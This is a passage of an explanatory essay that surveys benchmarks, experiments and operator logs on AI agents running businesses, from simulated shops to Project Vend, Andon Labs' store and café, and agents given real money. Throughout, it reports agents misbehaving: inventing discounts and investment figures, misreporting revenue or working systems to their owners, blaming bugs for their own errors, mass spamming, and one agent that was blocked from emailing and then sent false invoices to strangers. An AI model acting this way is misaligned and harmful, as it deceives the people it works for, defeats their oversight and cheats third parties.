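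### Running an online retailer

An online shop resembles Mollick's business more than a vending machine does. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each run a shop on a simulated Chinese marketplace. Each model ran its shop through the 2026 calendar year five times, starting with 100,000 yuan each time. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which supplied data from its own shopping sites and makes the Qwen models in the test.

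The agent can run up to four stores at once. It chooses from 6,886 products and buys from 576 suppliers, 152 of which are frauds. It works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in simulated time, and nearly everything it does takes time. Checking a bank balance takes 10 minutes, messaging suppliers takes 30 and opening a store takes an hour. An agent that checks its bank balance, warehouse and one store every morning spends more than 18 working days a year on these checks.

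When the context window is nearly full, the harness deletes the oldest material instead of compacting the conversation, and the agent keeps only what it has written in a notebook of up to 20 entries.

The agent also waits for its revenue. It pays suppliers immediately, but the platform holds the money from each sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. In one example, an order of 40 accessories costs 2,447 yuan on the first day and brings in its first cash on day 16. An agent whose bank balance is negative for ten mornings in a row goes bankrupt, even if it is selling at a profit.

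### How the simulator computes demand

The number of customers comes from a fixed formula. For each product on each day, the simulator starts with

$$\tilde{d} = \beta \times \phi \times w \times m \times \sigma \times \varepsilon \times \rho$$

Here *β* is the base demand for that category in that type of store. The other factors adjust it for the price (*φ*), the weekend (*w*), any promotion the agent has joined (*m*), the season (*σ*), events such as storms (*ε*) and the store's reputation (*ρ*). For example, if base demand is 10 units, then a low price (×1.2), a weekend (×1.25), a promotion (×2) and a middling reputation (×0.5) bring it to 15 units.

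The simulator then limits demand, because a market has only so many buyers. If *D* is the total of these figures for everything the agent sells in a category, and *κ* is the category's capacity, each product's demand becomes

$$d = \tilde{d} \times \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + D}$$

If the capacity is 30, one product with a demand of 15 sells 15 × 30/45, or 10 units. Two similar products with the same demand sell 15 units in total, and ten sell 25. The total never reaches 30, however many near-copies the agent adds. A similar limit applies to the whole store. For one real accessory in the test, on a Saturday with a promotion, the two limits cut demand from 128 units to 9. The agent also can't sell more than it has in stock.

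The agent never sees these numbers. It has to infer them from its sales, much as a shopkeeper would.

Because the formula is fixed, two agents that take the same actions finish with the same money, so a model can't win because its customers happened to be generous. The suppliers' prices also follow fixed rules. A language model writes the suppliers' messages, but a separate program decides which offers they accept. Fan and colleagues did this partly because an eloquent agent might otherwise talk a supplier played by a language model into selling below cost, which would test persuasion more than business sense.

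The formula also determines which abilities can affect the score. It has no factor for the text of a product page, so neither a well-written description nor an invented review earns anything. Before the limits are applied, a store with the worst possible reputation still has 15% of the demand it would have with the best.

### Rich, cheated and bankrupt

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 1.43 million yuan on average, about 14 times what it started with. The table gives the results for some of the 18 models. The third column is the share of inventory spending that went to fraudulent suppliers.

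| Model | Average final assets (yuan) | Spent on fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130,000 | 12.6% | 2 of 5 |
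| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money but ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. It could still make money because the simulated frauds are fairly mild. Some suppliers charge up to about one and a half times the lowest price an honest supplier would accept. In one case that lowest price was 101 yuan and the market price was 200, so an agent that paid a fraudster 152 could still resell at a profit. Other suppliers deliver only 60–70% of the order, or send defective goods that customers return. Opus 4.7 avoided nearly all of these frauds but made less than a fifth as much money as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have done much worse if frauds had taken the whole payment.

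Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of GPT-5.5's runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their revenue had arrived. Across all the models, agents had overdrawn bank accounts on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those they could have covered the shortfall with money already available to withdraw.

Sixteen of the 18 models also showed no clear sign of pushing prices down over the year when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. The deleted conversations may explain this, since an agent loses the old price unless it writes it down, and agents used only about 2% of their actions on the notebook. Of the two exceptions, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the researchers' own model, improved more.

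### Agents against written strategies

E-Commerce Bench shows which models earn more, but not whether 1.43 million yuan is a good result, because Fan and colleagues did not report how a competent merchant or a simple program would have done. They compared each model's result with those of the other models and with the money it started with.

A different Alibaba team made that comparison in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The team had 15 models run a shop selling to businesses in several countries, with $80,000 of starting capital and ten runs per model. The agent has to deal with tariffs, permits, customers' questions and competitors who change their prices and advertising. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of $188,488, but 51% of runs across all models lost money.

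Human experts also programmed strategies for the same market, which could use only the information available to the agents. The best strategy finished with $436,195. It updated its estimate of demand for each product with every sale and used these estimates to decide on prices, advertising and new stock.

Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price for each product in every country, despite having information that shipping costs and tariffs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they cost to supply. The model also paid an average of $51,750 per run in fines for trading without approval.

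The experts, though, had the advantage of designing their strategies for this particular market, and they presumably knew what kinds of problems it contained, while each model had to work out a plan as it went. The result shows that much more profit was available, but not that an ordinary shopkeeper in the same market would beat Gemini.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents against a simpler, rule-based program. The agents managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and paying 35 yuan each day they sent someone to a machine. The program used the newsvendor rule, an old method from inventory theory. If each missed sale loses 2 yuan of profit and each leftover drink wastes 1 yuan, the rule is to stock enough to meet demand two-thirds of the time, because 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The program estimated demand from the previous 30 days and restocked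 weekly.

The program finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product in the warehouse, had recorded no sales of it for weeks, and ordered 80 more.

All 15 runs still made money. "Lost to the baseline" therefore means something quite different here from losing money in Business Arena.

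### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares the best average result on each benchmark with a standard suggested by the benchmark's makers or by others. "Multiple" is final money divided by starting money.

| Benchmark | Best model | Multiple | Standard of comparison | Best model as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 33 | Estimated strong human strategy | 26% |
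| E-Commerce Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | None | – |
| Business Arena | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | Best strategy written by experts | 43% |
| AutoVend | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.7 | Newsvendor program | 147% |

The multiples alone are not very informative. Vending-Bench 2 has the highest mainly because its starting balance of $500 is small for a business that can take in thousands, and the same agent would have a much lower multiple if it started with $5,000. The last column is more informative, but each figure depends on how good the opponent was. If Shi and colleagues had asked experts to spend weeks on a strategy for AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol might have lost there too.

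AutoVend included smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the fact that four of five agents lost does not show how well the best AI available in October could do.

The kind of business may matter most. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena and 14th in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Keeping prices well above costs helped it in Business Arena, while running out of cash early hurt agents in E-Commerce Bench. A model's score therefore doesn't measure a general talent for business that would carry over to a shop selling prompts. AutoVend is especially unlike such a shop because it involves stock control, a problem with a well-known mathematical solution, and a prompt shop has no stock.

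### What the simulations add to Mollick's run

Unlike Mollick's experiment, the simulations repeat each test, run many models under the same conditions and measure profit rather than relying on a guess.

Repeating the test makes the largest difference. GPT-5.5 came third in E-Commerce Bench with an average of 702,000 yuan, but few single runs would have looked like that average. If its two bankrupt runs ended with roughly nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million. Someone who ran GPT-5.5 once would have reported either a failure or a large success. None of the three academic benchmarks tested Opus 4.5, the model Mollick used, but its successor, Opus 4.6, also went bankrupt in two of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they show that a single run can be badly misleading.

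These agents also ran their businesses day to day, which Claude Code never attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,668 actions per simulated year, and most of the models' actions were routine jobs such as shipping orders and withdrawing money. Claude Code worked on the prompt shop for 74 minutes and stopped. A benchmark score is evidence about an agent that runs a business every day, and such an agent would cost more than a website left to earn money by itself.

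The competitive version of Vending-Bench provides a small test of Karpf's argument that copies of a profitable business reduce one another's income. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it had the simulated location to itself and $10,530 when it shared one with Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Opus fell from $9,235 to $8,094 and Grok from $10,537 to $7,930. Their combined total fell by about 22%. This is consistent with Karpf's argument, though he was imagining thousands of sellers, not three. E-Commerce Bench can't test the argument because each agent plays alone, so its sales would not fall even if a thousand others made the same choice.

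### Customers who arrive by themselves

A simulator can only be as accurate as its assumptions about customers. AutoVend tests its assumptions more carefully than most. It bases its demand model on sales records from real vending machines and checks the model against eight weeks of sales not used to build it. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. For one machine in one week, the typical error was about 47%, compared with 56% from assuming that each machine would keep selling at the rate of the previous four weeks.

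The simulator's effect of prices on demand was not validated. It assumes a price elasticity between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the site. At an elasticity of 3, a 10% price increase makes a product about 25% less attractive to customers. At 1.5, it would be only 13% less attractive, and an agent that charged high prices would do much better, so the ranking of the models could change even if they behaved the same way.

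The benchmarks also fix the type of business and where it trades, choices Mollick left to Claude Code. An agent therefore can't fail by having a bad business idea, although it can choose bad products. When Pan and colleagues compared policies in Business Arena, choosing products based on evidence of demand was worth $63,600 more than the better of two careless alternatives, buying in bulk blindly or buying only the cheapest goods. Their agents also worked through structured tools, so the results don't show whether they could keep a real website running or handle a real inbox.

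Most importantly, every simulator provides buyers. People walk past the vending machine, and shoppers are already browsing the marketplace. Business Arena comes closest to the prompt shop's problem because its agents must advertise and compete for buyers, but those buyers exist whether or not a particular seller finds them.

In E-Commerce Bench's formula, the other factors all multiply base demand, *β*, which the simulator sets above zero for every kind of store. A new website that nobody has heard of, by contrast, has base demand close to zero, so a good price or a well-timed promotion has little effect. When Andon Labs let agents start their own businesses with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, ten of the 15 sold nothing.

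## What happened when agents tried to earn real money

People were asking AI models to make money for them well before Mollick did. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model it had $100 and he would do whatever it said to increase the sum. He called the experiment HustleGPT. GPT-4 suggested a website recommending environmentally friendly gadgets, and Fall built it and posted about his progress on Twitter. More of the money came from followers who wanted to invest than from customers.

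Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a much harder version as a test of AI. An agent would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help.

Most trials since then have used far smaller sums, and most of the agents earned little or nothing. Those that earned more usually had easy access to customers or an owner with a following.

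### T-shirts and charity drives in AI Village

In 2025, AI Digest, which runs AI Village, told four agents to open merchandise stores and compete to make the most profit. They had about three weeks and no money for advertising. Print-on-demand companies made each item after it was ordered, so the agents didn't need to buy stock.

Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126 from 24 orders, according to AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68 and OpenAI's o3 made $39, each from eight orders, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made $22 from four. At its pace, Opus would have made about $180 in a full month.

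Even this took a lot of human help. A staff member lent the agents his details for identity checks, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer noticed that the name was too long. Gemini blamed software bugs for what were mostly its own misclicks, and two staff members eventually stepped in. Viewers also misled Gemini with invented news of a boom in animal merchandise, and it designed a T-shirt with a Japanese bear on it.

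AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that Opus advertised by publishing more than 25 articles on a free website. One of them promised a mysterious 38.5% discount. The agent o3 went through Opus's checkout and found no discount. Nobody had told Opus to lie, so this resembles the invented claims in Mollick's shop. But Opus also misread its sales dashboard and thought it had far more orders than it did, so it may have believed some of what it advertised.

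AI Village has also run two charity drives. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the models were much more capable and had a similar number of hours. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the decline mainly to the audience. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, but by 2026 they could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty.

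The newer agents also misdirected much of their effort. They made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. GPT-5.4 barely reached ten followers on Twitter, where the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds a year earlier.

The quality of the agents' work can't easily explain why donations fell by about three-quarters between the two drives. Tekofsky's account suggests that the first group did well because people were curious about them. This is limited evidence about whether agents can run a business, because donations differ from sales and two drives a year apart make a poor experiment.

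### A vending machine with customers down the hall

Anthropic's Project Vend didn't have to find customers, because its shop was in the company's own lunchroom. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, a small fridge, under the name Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. Anthropic told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff at Andon Labs stocked the fridge and read Claudius's emails before they went out.

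Claudius lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic reported that it also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers.

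The second phase went much better. By December 2025 Claudius was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed many things by then:

- It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and a customer database kept track of orders.
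- It could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer.
- A second agent, Clothius, took over custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls.

Anthropic thought the required research was among the most effective changes, and it raised Claudius's prices and lengthened its delivery times. But the changes overlapped, and employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains, so it's unclear how much the better models contributed.

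Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform, but this probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

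Claudius still needed people to deliver goods, approve purchases and rescue it from bad decisions. It nearly signed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job at well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine. They talked it into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

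Project Vend shows that an agent with good tools and a patient staff can learn to sell at a profit to people who already want to buy from it. Mollick's shop would have had no such customers or staff.

### Rent, wages and an empty store

Andon Labs next tried running businesses on ordinary streets. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the name Luna, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to turn a profit.

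Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day and consults a board of humans when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

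The store looked like a boutique, but Luna forgot the window displays and ordered too many toilet seat covers. Luna told KTVU that the store could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. One early press report put the store's revenue at $2,000. In August Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A journalist who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot.

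Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini agent called Mona, also had trouble. It opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was the normal cost of opening a café. But Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

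Andon Labs says its vending machines could make a profit by late 2025, but in September 2026 the store and the café were still losing money. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the company blames high rent and wages and expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve. Mollick's website would have had neither expense, so these losses are weaker evidence about selling downloads than about retail.

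The journalist Evan Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, was closer to a software startup. Ratliff was joint chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and other agents ran sales, technology and human resources through Lindy.AI, a platform for AI employees. In about three months they produced a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time online on the user's behalf and emails a summary. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the app had some users but had not earned any money.

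Ratliff had more work because he had to check what the agents told him. He estimated that about 10% of it was made up. The head of technology reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance although nobody had done any development, and Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Once an agent invented something, the claim went into the agent's memory and the agent treated it as true from then on. When Ratliff joked about a company trip, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up $30 of credit before he stopped them.

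### A bank account and a deadline

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, ran a shorter trial in July 2026. It put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, and gave it the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent, which Bottleneck Labs called Saul, had $350, a bank account, a payment card, an email address and full control of a Mac computer for 24 hours.

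Saul made some useful changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for ways to promote it. Saul finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a total loss of $447, so most of it was presumably the cost of running the model. The total loss was about $89 per new user. Saul also lied and sent spam.

In September Bottleneck Labs repeated the trial with seven models. Each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a programmers' forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one complained in public. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it invoiced strangers for work it had not done. The false invoices totalled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models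 ran real businesses* (2026) states that the company cancelled them immediately.

The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, while model usage cost around $2,800. That is roughly $133 per agent per day, or $4,000 a month, even though nearly all of them chose to sleep most of the time. An agent running a business continuously at those prices would have to earn four times Mollick's target to cover its model fees. Mollick's subscription was far cheaper, but his agent stopped work after the site was ready.

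Make Me a Million-Bench, the Andon Labs test in which ten of 15 businesses sold nothing, was better controlled. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026 and had 77 hours to run them, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave every business a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. It also banned products that customers could get just by asking a chatbot, which would have ruled out Mollick's prompt packs.

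All 15 businesses lost money, making only 12 sales worth $698 in total. Claude made 11 of those sales but came second, with an average loss of $203 per business. Astra sold nothing and came first, with an average loss of $89. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

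Claude's results look better by revenue than by profit. The average order was about $58, so if Claude's orders were typical, its five businesses took in about $128 each. At that rate they would reach nearly $1,200 in a month, more than Mollick asked for if he meant sales. But each would have spent about $331 to bring in that $128. Andon Labs lists one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, that made two sales and lost $503, and another, Rescheck Desk, that made four and lost $134.

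Seventy-seven hours is also a very short time to judge a new business. Plenty of good ones spend more on advertising than they earn in their first three days, so a trial this short rewards an agent for not trying. A three-month run would be much more informative.

### Logs from people who let an agent loose

In the attempts most like Mollick's, individuals gave an agent a payment account and published a log. Agents wrote many of these logs themselves.

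In one post, Claude (2026) describes 22 days of work for a developer called Ryunosuke, who wanted $1 million in revenue and approved any spending himself. The agent built 11 products in the first three days, including a QR code maker, a résumé builder and a meme generator, all with working payment pages. It later added a tool that checks whether disabled people can use a website. Developers downloaded a free version 543 times, but the link to the paid report led back to the free results, so for a while nobody could buy it. In all, 24 visits reached a payment page and none ended in a payment.

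Auto Company's *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* (2026) reports the same result from a larger operation. Over 781 rounds of work, fourteen agents with roles such as chief executive, critic and head of marketing released more than 13 products but attracted no users.

Like Claude Code, other agents chose to sell prompt packs. Nyx, in *I gave an AI agent $7*, describes an agent that chose them because they need no stock and can be delivered instantly. It wrote two packs of 50 prompts and priced them at $12 each. Jarvis, in *Day 10*, sold prompt packs alongside a $97 guide to building a business with AI agents. Operation Talon had 21 products on sale, including prompt packs, but its only buyer chose a guide to starting an AI automation agency.

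Olivia (2026), in *I am an autonomous AI agent*, reports two sales in ten weeks. Both were of a $27 set of 50 instruction files for Cursor, an AI coding tool, so this agent was also selling a kind of prompt. The buyers had read an article by the agent and followed a link to its public code, then from there to the shop.

| Log | Model or software | Time | Money spent or available | Human help reported | Revenue |
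|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2026) | Claude | 22 days | $7.99 spent | Account access, approval of spending | $0 |
| Auto Company | 14 agents | 781 cycles | Not stated | None in daily decisions | $0 |
| Nyx | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 hours | $7 available, none spent | None after the start | $0 |
| Jarvis | Not stated | 10 days | Not stated | Email, browser and payment access | $0 |
| Operation Talon | OpenClaw, with a Claude subscription | 9 days | About $200 spent | A mission brief | $29 |
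| Olivia | Not stated | 10 weeks | Not stated | None | $54 |

These logs warrant considerable caution because the operators or their agents published them, and usually nobody else has checked the figures. Many are also advertisements. Olivia's post about its poor sales offers readers a $197 setup service, and Nyx's includes a discount code. Even a frank account of earning nothing can attract readers who might buy something. The logs also aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed.

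Some attempts also ended too early to show much about the product. Nyx's prompt packs had about 33 views. Even if 2% of visitors bought one, there would be a 51% chance of no sales from 33 visitors. Nyx's lack of revenue is therefore almost no evidence of whether people would have wanted the prompts.

### What stopped the sales

According to nearly all the logs, the obstacle was that nobody saw the products. Ryunosuke's agent could build a product in about 45 minutes, but Google showed the 60-plus pages it wrote to attract searches only 67 times a week, and nobody clicked. Its listing on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services, appeared 17 times in six days and brought no orders. More output didn't solve this. Olivia published more than 30 articles, but after its two early sales it went eight days without another while still publishing.

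The agents tried to reach audiences on existing platforms and ran into identity checks. Reddit automatically removed posts by Ryunosuke's agent because they came from a new account with no history of contributions. Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, required a CAPTCHA. Seller platforms rejected the temporary email addresses that Nyx's agent tried, but one eventually accepted an address from a service it had not yet blocked.

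Auto Company overstates the problem when it concludes from similar experiences that the internet is now "identity-gated" and that an anonymous AI company can't succeed. It cites the checks in Google's tool for website owners as one of the barriers, but Ryunosuke's agent used that tool, and Google listed its pages within three days of the move to a purchased domain. Once a human had supplied the accounts and $7.99, the agent could get its site into Google's index, but the site still had no visitors.

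Make Me a Million-Bench is better evidence on this point because Andon Labs handled the bank accounts and payment services beforehand. If identity checks had been the main problem, the agents should have sold much more than they did. Saul also had a bank account and an app already in Apple's store.

The effect of spam filters is harder to separate from the agents' own behaviour. X suspended the account of Ryunosuke's agent on its eighth day for replying to too many conversations with links. X also blocked about 40% of Olivia's attempted replies, and LinkedIn banned all of HurumoAI's agents, though Kyle had collected more than 300 connections by then. The filters were doing roughly what they are meant to do. Grok's messages to job seekers show why people would want such filters, even if they stop an honest agent from finding its first customer.

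The products were also often poor choices. Free QR code makers and JSON formatters (tools that tidy up data files) are easy to find, and the people most likely to need a JSON formatter can write their own. Ryunosuke's agent eventually wrote that developers won't pay for tools they can replicate with a prompt. The agents seem to have chosen products they could build quickly, without first finding anyone who wanted them.

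The agents also had strikingly similar ideas. Four of those in these individual logs sold prompt packs, including one that did well, and several others sold guides or instruction files for people who use AI agents. This gives some support, though not strong support, to Karpf's prediction that agents given the same command would crowd into the same few markets. People who publish these logs tend to write for other AI enthusiasts, and may steer their agents towards that audience. When Andon Labs banned anything a chatbot could provide, Claude came up with funeral programmes and fast translation.

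### Two agents that found buyers

An agent called Earendel did make money from prompt packs. *I gave my AI agent $50*, which Earendel's owner published in March 2026, reports that the agent had $50 and the goal of earning $750 for its own computer. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working around the clock. On 18 February it released a free prompt pack, and two days later it released a pack of 102 prompts for $12 or more, as the buyer chose. Within a week it had earned $880.30 from 26 customers.

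The owner, who posts on X as itsMeBennyB, says he set up the software, solved CAPTCHAs, approved the agent's tweets and accepted or rejected its ideas. He also posted about the experiment on Reddit, where more than 200,000 people saw it. Olivia, Nyx and the others had nothing comparable.

Earendel's customers paid an average of nearly $34 each, and one paid $185. If they had all paid the $12 asking price, the total would have been $312. The owner thought they were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF." The timing fits that explanation, since Earendel had only just passed $25 by the fifth day and nearly all the money came in during the last two. This was a real success, but it doesn't show that prompt packs can earn $880 every week, and people will probably find it less novel when another agent asks for a computer.

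Felix, an OpenClaw agent belonging to the entrepreneur Nat Eliason, is by far the largest documented success. In early January 2026, around the time of Mollick's experiment, Eliason told it to think of something it could make without any help and start selling it. Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* reports this instruction, and eBiz Facts' *New business ideas* adds that Eliason wanted to review the product when he woke up. Overnight, Felix built a website and wrote a guide called "How to Hire an AI".

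The guide earned Felix more than $1,000 on its first day, enough to meet Mollick's monthly target. Behind the Craft reports first-week sales of $3,500. After about two months, Felix told The Next New Thing that its total revenue was $177,417. About $76,000 came from the guide and ready-made agent personas, and $81,000 from Felix's own sales on Claw Mart, its marketplace for AI agent tools. Most of the rest was income from the marketplace itself.

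Felix is not a very reliable source on its own revenue. In the same interview, it mentioned reporting the wrong figure three nights in a row. But OpenClaw Report, a fairly sceptical account, says a revenue-checking service had verified the sales, and gives a total of about $195,000 by early March, nearly half of it in the cryptocurrency ether. OpenClaw Report also puts running costs at around $1,500 a month, so the business was very profitable on any of these figures.

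Felix's first instruction was similar to Mollick's, and the product was also a file that a language model could write in an evening. The biggest difference was probably Eliason's large following. According to OpenClaw Report, the customers had seen his posts and wanted an agent like his. Operation Talon, a rough comparison, used the same software and sold a similar guide on Felix's own marketplace for the same price, $29. It made one sale in nine days.

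Eliason also stayed involved, whereas Mollick had asked for a business that needed no such involvement. Eliason set the strategy and approved or changed Felix's plan every morning. "I still need him for every hard judgment call," Felix told The Next New Thing. Felix had once told a client three times that her system was working when it wasn't, until Eliason noticed and wrote Felix a checklist.

The founder of Polsia, a platform on which people start companies that agents run, reported an even larger figure, $4.5 million in annualized revenue after three months with no employees. But this was the platform's own revenue. *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, by bencera, still described thousands of customers' companies "each generating real revenue" as a long-term goal.

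### Mollick's students

Soon after his experiment, Mollick gave much the same tools to people who knew what they wanted. Students in his class at the University of Pennsylvania had four days to create a startup. Most were doctors, managers and company leaders studying for an executive MBA, and few had ever written code. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, financial models and pitches.

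One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* reports that most of the prototypes had a main feature that worked. Mollick estimated that the students had got about ten times further towards a real startup than earlier classes had in a full semester. He had no control group, though he has taught entrepreneurship for a decade and a half. Only a couple of the products were fully operational, and he doesn't report any sales, so the class is not evidence that people with AI earn more than AI alone.

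It does show that the people added years of experience in their own fields, which let them define a problem, tell the AI what a finished product should look like and notice when a financial model was wrong. They could also change direction without losing much when an idea turned out badly. Nobody did any of this for the prompt shop until Claude Code had finished.

Mollick sets out when such delegation saves time. Suppose a task would take an expert seven hours, the AI's work is good enough 72% of the time, and writing the request, waiting and checking take about two hours. If the expert has to do the whole task again after a failure, the average time is

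$$2 + 0.28 \times 7 \approx 4 \text{ hours}$$

which saves about three hours. The saving depends on being able to recognise a failure quickly. A doctor can probably check a medical report in an hour, but nobody can tell in an hour whether strangers will pay for a prompt pack. The only reliable check is to offer it to them and wait, and Ryunosuke's agent waited for weeks.

### The honest version of the shop

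A reader of One Useful Thing proposed an honest test of Mollick's idea, but AI Village does not appear to have run it. AI Village's merchandise contest took place before Mollick's experiment, and its agents had viewers to help them and buy from them.

*A business with nobody at the desk*, by Running Unattended, describes the closest attempt. An agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card, and Tally makes the decisions. Its rules forbid fake reviews, spam, deceptive design and pretending to be human. Tally sells a guide to running an agent like itself for $39, the same price as Mollick's packs, with a free sample chapter and a 14-day refund.

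By the second day, Tally had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It had found another AI that was publicly selling similar products and still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Two days are far too few to judge the business, and Tally was selling a guide rather than a prompt pack. Earendel is a closer match because it sold prompts. It presented them openly as an AI's work, and its owner's account mentions no invented customers. Its sales are evidence against Downes's suspicion that such a shop could only make money by cheating people, although the buyers were partly paying for a good story.

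A proper test would need an ordinary owner and a site that doesn't rely on a story or false reviews. It wouldn't need many visitors to rule out the more hopeful guesses. If 2% of visitors bought a pack, 150 visitors would give a 95% chance of at least one sale and would cost $105 at 70 cents a click.
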